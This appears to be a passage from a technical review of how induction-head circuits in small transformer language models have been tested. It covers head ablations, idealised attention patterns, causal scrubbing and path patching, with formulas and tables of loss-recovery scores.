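These proofs and experiments show that the two-head circuit is sufficient for copying and that gradient descent can find it, but not that a model trained on text uses only this circuit. Even when copying is the only goal, a different architecture can lead to a different solution. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three induction circuits that compete in a model with three single-head layers, where the random seed affects which circuit the model ends up using.

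Predicting text also requires much more than copying. *How Transformers Get Rich* studies a target that combines copying with a fixed rule based on the last few tokens. Even with this one additional rule, the model partly learns the fixed rule first, then goes through a plateau before an induction head appears.

A more important difference for the minimal circuit is that a single token in text is often ambiguous, like "urs" in "Dursley" and "bursar", whereas in all of these tasks matching a single token, image or vector is enough to find the right answer. *How Transformers Get Rich* proves that two attention layers can match several tokens without MLPs, if layer 0 has enough heads to look back different distances. A two-layer language model can therefore go beyond the minimal circuit and would predict text better by doing so, while models trained on these artificial tasks would not benefit.

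## Evidence from removing heads and idealising their attention

Researchers can delete a head from a model trained on text and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. This shows whether the predictions depend on the head, but not how the head works. A harder test replaces the head's attention with the pattern the explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should barely change.

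### Removing one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their small models, with and without MLPs, and ran each altered model on 10,000 passages. They repeated these ablations throughout training, for a total of more than 50,000. The six attention-only models alone have 252 heads, and each model has 200 snapshots. They did not try this on their large models, where the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the number of parameters.

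They describe two procedures. In a full ablation, they replace the head's output with zeros and let the model recompute everything that comes after, including later attention patterns. Their main results use a pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs on the same text:

1. Run the intact model, save every attention pattern and discard the predictions.
2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

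The two procedures give the same result for an induction head in a two-layer model, because no later head reads its output, but they can differ greatly for a previous-token head. In the pattern-preserving version, the induction head at the second "urs" still attends to "ley", because its saved pattern comes from the intact model. This version removes only the previous-token head's direct effect on the logits and whatever later heads would have copied from it. It therefore cannot test K-composition, the one connection between heads that the minimal circuit requires.

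In the image-label model that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied, removing the previous-token heads did almost no harm when the attention patterns stayed fixed, but did a lot of harm when the patterns could change. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar dependence on previous-token heads in larger models with MLPs. Removing eight of these heads from Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after removing a matched set of random heads. The evidence is less clear in OLMoE 1B-7B, where removing random heads also reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%.

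### What the knock-outs found

For each ablation, Olsson and colleagues measured the change in the in-context learning score, the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. They conclude that "almost all" of the in-context learning in the small attention-only models appears to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This result adds to the training evidence, which could not rule out that other mechanisms took over later.

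They also checked whether removing a head undoes the phase change. Let $\ell$ be the list of a snapshot's losses on 10,000 tokens, and $\ell_{-h}$ the same list after removing head $h$. They computed

$$(\ell_{-h} - \ell)\cdot d, \qquad d = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\lVert \ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}} \rVert},$$

where "start" and "end" refer to the phase change. A negative result means that removing the head partly undoes the phase change. As mentioned earlier, induction heads have this effect, but they are not the only heads that do. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that develops in the second half of training has a similar effect without being an induction head. Olsson and colleagues do not know what it does.

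Ablation suits attention-only models because all information from context must pass through a head and, when attention patterns are fixed, the heads contribute almost additively to the logits. In models with MLPs, removing a head can disrupt neurons unrelated to its normal role, and Olsson and colleagues regard their results for these models as only suggestive.

However, removing heads one at a time can hide their joint effect, because the loss is not a sum of each head's contribution. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tokens, all with a logit of 0 except the correct one, to which two heads each add 8. Removing either head raises the loss from almost zero to 0.29 nats, but removing both raises it to 6.9. Layer normalisation can hide more of the effect, because it rescales whatever remains in the residual stream.

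Larger models have many more heads that could contribute to copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the induction target. This eliminated 3.6% to 63.7% of the benefit from repetition, depending on the model. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has far fewer possible substitutes, though its induction heads can still overlap in function.

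### Why removing other heads raises the score

Removing most of the other heads increased in-context learning, as measured by the score. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. If an ablation damages the model's ability to use general knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the intact model has a loss of 4.0 nats at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, a gain of 0.4 from context. Removing a head that completes common phrases might raise these losses to 4.2 and 3.7. The loss rises less at token 500 because many of the phrases have already appeared by then, so an induction head can complete them. The gain from context would then be 0.5 nats, even though the model predicts worse at both positions.

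The score can also miss copying, because it is only a difference. If a crude copying head helps equally at both positions, removing it leaves the score unchanged. The score also misses any copying that an induction head does within the first 50 tokens, since it measures only the additional benefit at token 500. The finding that almost all in-context learning comes from induction heads is therefore compatible with some copying by other heads. One also cannot read the ablation effects as shares of a fixed total, because some heads change the score in the opposite direction.

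The score's name has also proved misleading. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the score with few-shot accuracy, the rate at which a model completes a task correctly after seeing ten examples, in twelve larger models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also identified function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected the loss-based score more than removing function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the score the "token-loss difference" instead. Their results are weak evidence about two-layer models, but they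 show that removing the same heads can strongly affect one measure of in-context learning and hardly affect another.

### Replacing a head's attention with an ideal pattern

A knock-out removes everything a head does. If an induction head matched three tokens instead of one, or sometimes attended to tokens for reasons unrelated to repetition, deleting it would still damage copying. The knock-outs therefore show that the model needs its induction heads for copying, but they don't show that those heads follow the simple rule.

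Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the rule more directly, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper. Redwood's two-layer models often developed one previous-token head and one induction head. Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablating that head:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

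A share of 100% means the ideal pattern works as well as the real one, and a share of zero means it works no better than removing the head.

Making the layer-0 head attend exactly to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, Scherlis used a simple approximation that attends to the first token of the text and to exact one-token matches, which recovered about 65%. The heads also matched pairs of tokens, continuing A B C … A B with C. Adding these matches to the approximation recovered another 10%.

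If ablating the induction head raised the loss from 3.50 to 3.60 nats, for example, the one-token rule would bring it back to about 3.535, and the two-token matches would bring it to about 3.525. (Scherlis reports only the percentages.)

These experiments changed where a head attends but left its trained OV circuit unchanged, so they test only the attention half of the explanation. Scherlis separately reports on the copying half, finding that the induction head's OV circuit copies tokens with some fuzzy matching of words with similar meanings. The experiments also don't measure copying by other heads, because those heads kept working normally.

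The 99% is a share of the damage from ablating the previous-token head, which includes the loss of any help that head gives with ordinary phrases, while the 65% is a share of the damage from ablating the induction head. Multiplying them would so not give the accuracy of the whole circuit, and Scherlis does not report a run with both patterns idealised at once. His one-paragraph comment also leaves out the text he used, the kind of ablation and how much the results varied between models.

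### The missing quarter

About a quarter of the loss difference remains unexplained even with two-token matches. Scherlis does not analyse this remainder, but *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a later Redwood study of a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, suggests several possible causes.

The researchers found that the induction heads used information from the last three tokens, whereas Scherlis's pattern used only two. They also suggested that the heads may copy certain tokens more strongly than others. This would make sense in ordinary text, where the token that followed an earlier "urs" is a good guide to what comes after the next one, but the token that followed an earlier "the" usually is not. A rule that copies equally strongly in both cases would make many bad predictions that a trained head could avoid.

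Matches between related words could also account for some of the missing quarter. In the later model, a layer-0 head at "GOP" attends to earlier appearances of "Democratic" and "Party". The researchers connect this with a softer form of induction, which an exact-match pattern leaves out. Some of the missing quarter may not involve induction at all, since they think these heads probably do other things too.

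Irregularities in the previous-token head are a less likely cause. In the later model, this head attends from "ve" to "I" in "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and after "a" or "an" it often attends two places back. But in Scherlis's models, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference, so similar irregularities there could explain much of the missing quarter only if ablating the previous-token head raised the loss far more than ablating the induction head did.

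The missing quarter is also a net figure. The ideal pattern may recover nearly all the benefit on some tokens and make predictions on others worse than they would be with no induction head. The figure therefore does not imply that a quarter of the head's behaviour is something other than one- and two-token matching.

### Cutting one connection at a time

Scherlis's method tests a head's attention as a whole. Another approach removes an earlier head's output from only one of the later head's inputs. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* applies this to its model with two layers and one head per layer. To test Q-composition, for instance, it subtracts the first head's output $h_1$ from what the second head's queries read:

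$$q = W_Q\,(x - h_1), \qquad k = W_K\,x, \qquad v = W_V\,x .$$

The keys and values are still computed from the full residual stream $x$. Applying the same subtraction to the keys would test the connection that a pattern-preserving ablation leaves intact.

The model is much simpler than Anthropic's or Redwood's. It has no MLPs or layer normalisation, its residual stream has eight dimensions, and its vocabulary consists of six names and two markers. Each input lists two names and repeats one of them, and the model has to predict the other. There are only 60 possible sequences.

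As reported earlier, accuracy fell by about 100% without Q-composition, 93% without V-composition and 27% without K-composition. If the intact model gets every sequence right, these drops correspond to 60, 56 and 16 errors. Guessing between the two names would produce only about 30. The first two ablations therefore not only remove information but also usually cause the disrupted head to select the wrong name. This is a general problem with removing an input that a head was trained to use, and it can make a connection look more important than it is.

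The same paper shows that a model can depend on a connection that its task does not require. A model with one layer and two heads also solves the task perfectly, without composition. One head promotes both names, and the other raises the correct name relative to the wrong one.

### A circuit that matches on both sides

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied induction in masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The models, trained on web text, have one to three attention-only layers with sixteen heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They read in both directions but are otherwise similar in design to the models in which researchers first found induction heads.

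Induction again requires two layers. In layer 0, one head records the token before each position and another records the token after it. About four induction heads in layer 1 then attend to a position with the same neighbours as the masked one and copy its token. The mask token is the same at every masked position, so the query, like the key, has to come from the layer-0 heads. The circuit therefore uses both Q-composition and K-composition, whereas the minimal circuit takes its query directly from the current token.

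Catruna and Radoi measured how much repeating a random sequence raises the log probability of the correct token. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over sequences without repetition, letting later attention patterns change. In the three two-layer models they analysed, the benefit of repetition was 3.5 to 3.9 nats. Removing the previous-token head reduced the benefit by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the next-token head reduced it by 1.6 to 2.1. In each model the two reductions add up to more than the benefit itself, because both ablations disrupt the same copying step.

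They also tested what each head contributes, which a drop in performance alone cannot show. They gave the model two earlier passages. One matched only the token to the left of the gap and supported answer A, and the other matched only the token to the right and supported answer B. The intact model gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A. General damage to the model would not explain these opposite shifts, so they are good evidence that the two heads work as described.

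Even so, Catruna and Radoi call their circuit a "simplification of a slightly wider local circuit". Weaker layer-0 heads attend two places away, and removing one of them worsens prediction by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. They measured the value of the extra context directly by varying how many of the gap's neighbours matched the earlier passage. The benefit was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two on each side, and longer matches added almost nothing.

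The second pair of neighbours adds about 2 nats, more than expected from removing the weaker heads one at a time. In random text a single neighbour usually identifies the right place, so the extra match helps mainly by making the induction heads attend to that place more strongly. In the two-layer models, even the selected induction heads gave it only 25% to 56% of their attention. This may be why a second token matters so much more here than in Scherlis's experiment. His idealised pattern could already attend strongly to a one-token match, so a second token would help mainly when several earlier passages matched.

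## Causal scrubbing of the induction circuit

The minimal circuit hypothesis is that an induction head's keys come only from the previous-token head, and its queries and values come only from token embeddings. Removing a head or idealising its attention tests one part of this hypothesis at a time. In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method that tests all of it in a single experiment. On a two-layer attention-only model, the minimal circuit preserved 35% of the benefit of the induction heads. A more complicated version, reached after five refinements, preserved 89%.

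### How the method works

Researchers first write the model as a graph whose nodes are computations and whose edges pass results between them. They then draw a second, simpler graph of their explanation and match its nodes to nodes in the model. Any part of the model they leave unmatched should not affect the behaviour they want to explain.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C does nothing useful. This explanation permits two kinds of swap:

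- Researchers can replace A's output on the input 5, 6, 7 with its output on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. They can't do the same with B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
- They can replace C's output with its output on any other input. They can also change the second and third numbers that A receives, since only the first should affect its answer.

The algorithm starts at the model's output and works back to the input, choosing at random among the replacements the explanation allows at each step. Each path through the model gets its own copy of the input, so a component can receive different inputs on different paths. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before, even though its internal values now come from a mixture of inputs.

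Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps in the same run, so it gives a single score for the whole explanation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the method as impractical for more complicated explanations, because the number of paths grows exponentially and each path requires a partial run of the model. The method also only tests explanations, so researchers must find them another way.

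For the induction heads, the Redwood researchers used a simple form of the method that largely avoids this problem. They paired each text with another chosen at random. They gave the original text to the paths that the explanation counts as important and the random text to all other paths, so nearly all of their swaps were of the second kind.

This kind of test checks where information comes from. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the work, that one such hypothesis about induction heads specifies which paths matter but not what the model computes along them. The heads keep their trained weights throughout the test. Even a perfect score would not show whether they use the information to match and copy tokens, so the evidence for that still has to come from the weights and from repeated random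 sequences.

### Why the replacement comes from another text

Most of the ablations described so far replaced a head's output with zeros or an average. Zeros lack features that the output has on every text, such as its typical size, and later parts of the model may depend on those features. An average can be a value that the head never produces. An output from a different text has all the usual features but carries no information about the current text, so substituting it is a better test of whether that information matters.

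The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example with three modules. The model normally uses the first two, but because random parts of it were switched off during training, it has learned to fall back on the third when the second outputs zero. Setting the second module's output to zero triggers this fallback, so the module looks useless. Replacing that output with the module's output on a different input does not trigger the fallback, and performance drops.

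The replacement can also introduce misleading information. A head that should supply the token "urs" may now supply "Paris", and the induction head has no mechanism for detecting the error. A low score can therefore mean either that the missing path carried important information or that a minor path began supplying misleading information.

### The model and its heads

The Redwood model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLP layers, and layer normalisation before each attention layer. It was trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. As in Anthropic's two-layer models, position vectors enter only the queries and keys, which rules out pointer arithmetic. This also makes the swaps cleaner, because the two texts have the same positions and differ only in their tokens.

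The researchers identified the heads from their attention patterns. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", heads 1.5 and 1.6 attended from the last "urs" to an earlier "ley". When the current token had not appeared before, they tended to attend to the start of the text. In layer 0, head 0.0 attended mostly to the previous token, but it sometimes attended to the current token, as at "to". At "Barcelona", it gave much of its attention to the start marker.

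*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) reports the same three head numbers in a model of the same design, used for a later retest. Because the heads were selected by eye, the experiments cover only two heads. If another layer-1 head also did some copying, it kept working normally in every run and did not affect the score.

### Choosing tokens where induction helps

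Most tokens in a web page have little to do with copying, so the researchers restricted the test to places where it is likely to help. They did this by comparing two simple ways of predicting the next token. The first uses only bigram statistics. If $p$ is the probability that B follows A in the training data, it predicts B with probability $p$. The second adjusts this according to what has followed A earlier in the same text:

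$$P(B \mid A) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\,(m-n)\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of earlier occurrences of A followed by B, $n$ is the number followed by something else, and $\beta$ sets how much each occurrence counts. The function $\sigma$ converts the result back into a probability. For example, if $p$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 1, and B followed all three earlier occurrences of A, the probability rises to 0.69. If B followed only one of four, it falls to about 0.015.

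For every token A, the researchers averaged each method's loss over all occurrences of A. If the second method's average loss was lower by more than a small threshold, they put A on a list. They then measured the model's predictions only at positions where the current token is on the list, using 300-token texts from outside the training data.

This selection depends on the current token, not the next one. If "urs" is on the list, the test includes the first "urs" in a text, where there is nothing to copy yet, and cases where a new token follows it. Redwood Research chose this design to study how the model decides when to use induction as well as how it copies. The researchers expected other ways of choosing the list to give similar results. When they measured the loss on all tokens instead, every explanation recovered a smaller share of it.

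### The loss with the induction heads scrambled

On the selected tokens, the intact model has a loss of 0.160. When heads 1.5 and 1.6 receive the other text and everything else receives the real one, the loss is 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the benefit that an explanation of the two heads has to account for:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

The scale works like Scherlis's, with 0% for scrambled heads and 100% for the intact model. Scores can fall outside this range. For instance, the score is negative if a partial scrub gives the heads inputs so misleading that the model does worse than when they contribute nothing useful.

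The losses look strangely low. A loss of 0.160 nats would mean that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 85%, which is hard to believe for such a small model on web text. The average may run over all tokens and count the unselected ones as zero, which would make both losses too small by the same factor but leave the percentages correct.

The baseline makes this a demanding test. In the general version of the method, 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the model's predictions, so an explanation's score counts everything the model has learned, whereas here it counts only what the two induction heads add.

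### The result for the minimal circuit

The researchers tested the three parts of the minimal circuit separately before combining them. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the real token at position $i$, and mark everything that comes from the other text with a prime. Leaving out normalisation and positions, the inputs to an induction head become

$$q_i = W_Q\,(e_i + a'_i), \qquad k_j = W_K\,(e'_j + p_j + r'_j), \qquad v_j = W_V\,(e_j + a'_j).$$

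The term $a'$ is the combined output of all eight layer-0 heads on the other text, and $r'$ is the same output without head 0.0's contribution. Queries and values therefore get real information only from the embedding, and keys get it only from $p_j$, the output of head 0.0.

Even this term is only partly real. Because head 0.0 should attend by position alone, the researchers took its attention pattern $A'$ from the other text and used a real token only at the previous position:

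$$p_j = A'_{j,\,j-1}\,W_{OV}\,e_{j-1} + \sum_{m \ne j-1} A'_{jm}\,W_{OV}\,e'_m .$$

Scrubbing only the values recovered 90% of the loss, only the keys 79%, and only the queries 51%. Scrubbing all three at once recovered 35%. This corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, which is closer to the 0.213 of the scrambled heads than to the 0.160 of the intact model.

The most studied part of the circuit, the connection from the previous-token head to the keys, did fairly well despite the strict test. The largest error was in the queries, where the minimal circuit gives layer 0 no role.

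### Other routes for the same token

The first refinement explains much of the problem with the queries. Several layer-0 heads attend substantially to the current token. At "urs", such a head writes a transformed copy of "urs" into the residual stream, so the induction head can read the token from both the embedding and this copy. Its query weights presumably developed to use both. The test of the minimal circuit replaced the transformed copy with that of an unrelated token, so the query partly searched for whatever had followed that unrelated token.

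The researchers therefore let every layer-0 head pass on real information from only one position, which was the current token for queries and values and the previous token for keys. They still took all the layer-0 attention patterns from the other text, so a head could contribute whatever it contributes in a typical text but could not adjust its attention to the text at hand.

The joint score rose from 35% to 62%, the largest gain of any refinement. The query score alone rose from 51% to 76%, and the value score from 90% to 97%.

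This gain comes from letting the induction heads receive the same information by more routes than the minimal circuit allows, so it does not require a different copying rule. The minimal circuit's routes alone account for 35% of the benefit, but the same information accounts for at least 62% when the additional routes are included. The 62% figure is close to the 65% that Scherlis recovered with exact one-token matches in other Redwood models, although the two experiments measure different things.

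### The last three tokens

The second refinement lets queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it, while values still depend only on the current token. The joint score rose to 76%, with 87% for queries and 91% for keys. The researchers tried other sets of positions and found that this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the improvement.

They expected more context to help for two reasons. First, the heads might respond more strongly when two tokens match, which helps to tell "Dursley" from "bursar". Second, the key can now include "ley" itself, so the heads could favour some candidates over others, for example by copying a piece of a surname readily but rarely copying a comma.

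The experiment does not separate these two effects, so the 14 points it adds do not measure the contribution of longer matches. A three-token window can also match at most two tokens in a row, because one of the three tokens in the key is the candidate for copying and only the other two can line up with the end of the current text.

### Heads that attend to every copy of a token

About a quarter of the benefit was still missing, and the researchers traced much of it to three more layer-0 heads. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, attend to all earlier copies of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one text, head 0.2 spread its attention over every "Democratic" so far.

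Such a head does the same job as one that attends only to the current position. In layer 0, a head's values depend only on the token, so every copy of a token $t$ has the same value. If $C$ is the set of positions where $t$ occurs, then

$$\sum_{m \in C} A_{im}\,W_{OV}\,e_m = \Bigl(\sum_{m \in C} A_{im}\Bigr)\,W_{OV}\,e_t .$$

Only the total attention to the copies matters. This total is often nearly 1 in the intact model but usually much lower in the scrubbed model, because the attention pattern comes from a text in which the copies are somewhere else. The researchers give 0.3 as an example average. In that case, the scrub replaces most of a useful signal with noise, even though the head's behavior is consistent with the circuit.

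The third refinement leaves these three heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed when computing queries and keys. The joint score rose to 91%, and each of the three separate scores was at least 97%. But this version is a much less specific account of how the model works, because half of the layer-0 heads can now pass any information from the real text to the queries and keys, including the links that head 0.2 makes between related words such as "GOP" and "Democratic".

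The fourth refinement restores most of the lost detail. The researchers split the output $a$ of each same-token head into two parts:

$$a = b + (a - b).$$

The first part, $b$, is what the head would output if it attended only to the current position. The second part is the head's actual output minus $b$. They computed $b$ from the real text and the second part from the other text, and used the sum only for the queries. They left the rest of the second refinement unchanged.

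The joint score was 86%. The query score was 97%, compared with 87% in the second refinement and 98% with the heads unscrubbed. Nearly everything useful that the three heads add to the queries is therefore another copy of the current token. The heads again provide a second route for information that the minimal circuit already includes, so the 62% from the first refinement probably underestimates how much one-token matching can explain. Redwood Research treated the 86% as the main result.

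### Exceptions in the previous-token head

The remaining gap was mostly in the keys, at 91%. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token, and when the scrub substitutes its attention from a text where it attends elsewhere, the induction head fails to find the match.

The fifth refinement divides positions into typical and atypical ones. A position is atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or part of certain curly quotation marks or apostrophes, or if the current token is a full stop or "to". At each position, the researchers took the attention pattern only from texts in which that position is in the same class. Only this refinement uses the first kind of swap, in which the replacement must agree with the original in some respect.

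The key score rose from 91% to 94%, and the joint score from 86% to 89%. The researchers call the rule clearly somewhat wrong, since the head behaves differently after "a" than at a full stop. The rule also misses other exceptions, some of which make sense for copying. For instance, skipping the apostrophe in "I've" lets the head record that "ve" follows "I". The version with special cases scores within two points of the one that left four heads unscrubbed, and it is much more specific.

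### Why the joint score is so much lower

In every version, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores. The researchers do not report these products, which were calculated from their scores. The losses in the table were converted from their percentages.

| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% | 0.194 |
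| Average layer-0 attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% | 0.180 |
| Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% | 0.173 |
| Previous-token and same-token heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% | 0.165 |
| Same-token heads treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% | 0.167 |
| Special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% | 0.166 |

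For the minimal circuit, the separate shortfalls are 49, 21 and 10 points. The joint score would be 20% if these added up, and could be as high as 51% if they all came from the same predictions, so that the smaller errors didn't lower it further. The actual score of 35% is between the two and almost equal to the product of the separate scores. The lower rows of the table add little evidence, because adding the shortfalls and multiplying the scores give nearly the same answer when every score is close to 100%.

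We would expect a product if copying needed a good query, a good key and a good value, and the three went wrong roughly independently. Each scrub would then remove the same fraction of whatever benefit the others had left. We can't confirm this from the averages, which don't show which predictions each scrub damages. But they suggest that the 35% reflects three moderate errors that compound, with no sign of a further failure that appears only when all the parts of the circuit have to work together. By the same arithmetic, perfecting only the account of the queries would have raised the score from 35% to about 71%.

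### How wrong the minimal circuit is

The Redwood researchers concluded that their "initial naive hypothesis is quite incorrect" for these heads, but they were not surprised. Before revealing the result, they asked some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to guess it, and the guesses were roughly right. These researchers evidently did not think that the simplest form of the two-head circuit was the whole mechanism, which fits the original paper's description of it as a minimal version. Readers who knew the circuit only from short summaries would probably have guessed much higher. One of the Redwood researchers later wrote that the results showed induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed".

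A score of 86% or 89% is harder to interpret. Each refinement except the fourth gave the heads more information from the real text, and an explanation that allowed every path would score 100% without explaining anything. In a comment a few months after publication, one of the method's authors admitted confusion about what the percentages mean. This author thought a score of about 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but that lower scores leave open whether it is mostly right with some details missing or too incomplete to be useful.

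Like Scherlis's percentages, these scores are net figures. A scrub that weakens induction improves some predictions, such as that of the first "Mrs Potter", and these gains offset losses on other tokens. The score can therefore be high even when the scrubbed model behaves differently from the original on many tokens. For this reason, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the difference token by token in their retest.

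The two heads probably do other things besides induction, so the remaining 11% may come from those functions rather than from a failure to explain induction. The lower scores on the full set of tokens are consistent with this, since the other functions would account for more of the heads' contribution on tokens where copying rarely helps.

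## Path patching, and why the percentages differ between studies

The minimal circuit's 35% is an average over tokens that Redwood Research picked because copying tends to help there. A few months later, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested almost the same hypothesis in a model of the same design, but they used every token of ordinary web text and counted errors more strictly. In their test, the minimal circuit explained 28.2%.

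### Separating the paths

Path patching works much like the simple form of causal scrubbing that Redwood had used on induction heads. Both methods run the real text through the paths that a hypothesis lists as important and a different text through all the others.

Researchers first have to write the network so that each path has its own input. Consider two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the residual stream. The network computes

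$$f_1\bigl(f_0(x_1) + x_2\bigr) + f_0(x_3) + x_4 ,$$

where $x_1$ to $x_4$ are normally four copies of the same text. Someone who believes that $f_1$ makes no use of $f_0$'s output can test this by changing only $x_1$. The layer $f_0$ still affects the output directly through $x_3$, whereas an ordinary ablation of $f_0$ would remove both effects.

All the unlisted paths receive the same replacement text. This matters when two paths cancel on real data, for example because one layer erases information that another path carries. If the two paths received different replacement texts, they would no longer cancel, and both would look important.

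Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 passages that the model had not seen in training. As in the scrubbing experiments, they changed only the inputs to heads 1.5 and 1.6 and let the other layer-1 heads run normally.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Let $\ell_t$ be the intact model's loss on token $t$. Let $\ell^{H}_t$ be the loss when only the listed paths get the real text, and $\ell^{0}_t$ the loss when the two induction heads get nothing but the other text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define

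$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}_t\,\lvert \ell^{H}_t - \ell_t\rvert}{\operatorname{mean}_t\,\lvert \ell^{0}_t - \ell_t\rvert}.$$

A score of 0% means the hypothesis does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant. A score of 100% requires the right loss on every token. The loss recovered metric in the scrubbing study doesn't take absolute values, so 100% there requires only the right average loss.

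One of their passages mentions "the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" by induction and is wrong. The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". In an average, that improvement offsets damage elsewhere. The losses below are invented to show how far this can go:

| Token | Intact model | Induction heads scrambled | Listed paths only |
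|---|---|---|---|
| "ley" after "D", "urs" | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| "Jazz" after "Newport" | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

The patched model has the same average loss as the intact one, so by the scrubbing formula the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But the patched model's loss is off by 0.7 nats on each token. Scrambling the heads changes the losses on the two tokens by 2.0 and 1.0 nats, or 1.5 on average, so the proportion explained is $1 - 0.7/1.5$, about 53%.

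The absolute measure has a drawback too, because it counts noise. If a replacement text raises the loss slightly on half the tokens and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average loss doesn't change, but the absolute measure counts every change as unexplained. The measure also depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it doesn't count a path that only moves probability among wrong tokens.

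### The minimal circuit on every token

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the three parts of the minimal circuit separately, then together. They also added paths in three steps:

| Listed paths | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal circuit | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Plus same-position paths through layer 0 | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Plus a three-token window | 86.2% | – | – | 55.2% |
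| Plus the attended token, for head 1.5's keys | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The path patching study tested a looser version of the claim about keys than the scrubbing study did. In this version, head 0.0 kept its real attention pattern and could read the current token or any earlier one. The looser claim still scored only 53.3%, compared with 79% in the scrubbing study, so a stricter hypothesis cannot explain the lower score. The measure and the choice of tokens are more likely causes.

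In the scrubbing study, the joint score almost equalled the product of the three separate scores, but here it is 28.2%, well above the product of 16.6%. There is no reason to expect the two to match when the scores use absolute errors. If patching the queries already moves the loss on "ley" by a nat, patching the keys as well may add little, or may even move the loss back.

Barez and colleagues state that the circuit is sufficient in the small model. A score of 28.2% counts against the stronger reading of that statement, because the minimal paths in this trained model are not enough to reproduce what the two induction heads contribute. *Some common confusion about induction heads* defends a more modest claim. With only one path each for the keys, queries and values, the minimal circuit would probably recover the most loss, although the heads use many more paths.

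### Same positions and longer matches

The largest gain again came from letting the induction heads receive the same token by more routes. The first step added paths from the current token through any of the eight layer-0 heads to the queries, and matching paths for the values and keys. This raised the joint score by about 20 points. Wang and colleagues count head 0.5 in the Timaeus model as part of the induction circuit, and it may provide a similar route.

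For the queries, the researchers ran layer 0 on a spliced text in which only the current token was real. This avoids the scrubbing study's problem with heads that attend to every copy of a token. In a spliced text, there is usually only one copy for such a head to attend to, at the current position, so its output should be roughly the same as on the real text.

This step did little for the keys, and it stopped head 0.0 from passing on tokens before the previous one. The researchers inferred that those older tokens were useful, and noticed that head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens at once. They then let the keys draw on the three tokens before the attended one, and the queries on the current token and the two before it. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. With values unrestricted, the score for queries and keys rose from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the joint score from 48.6%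 to 55.2%.

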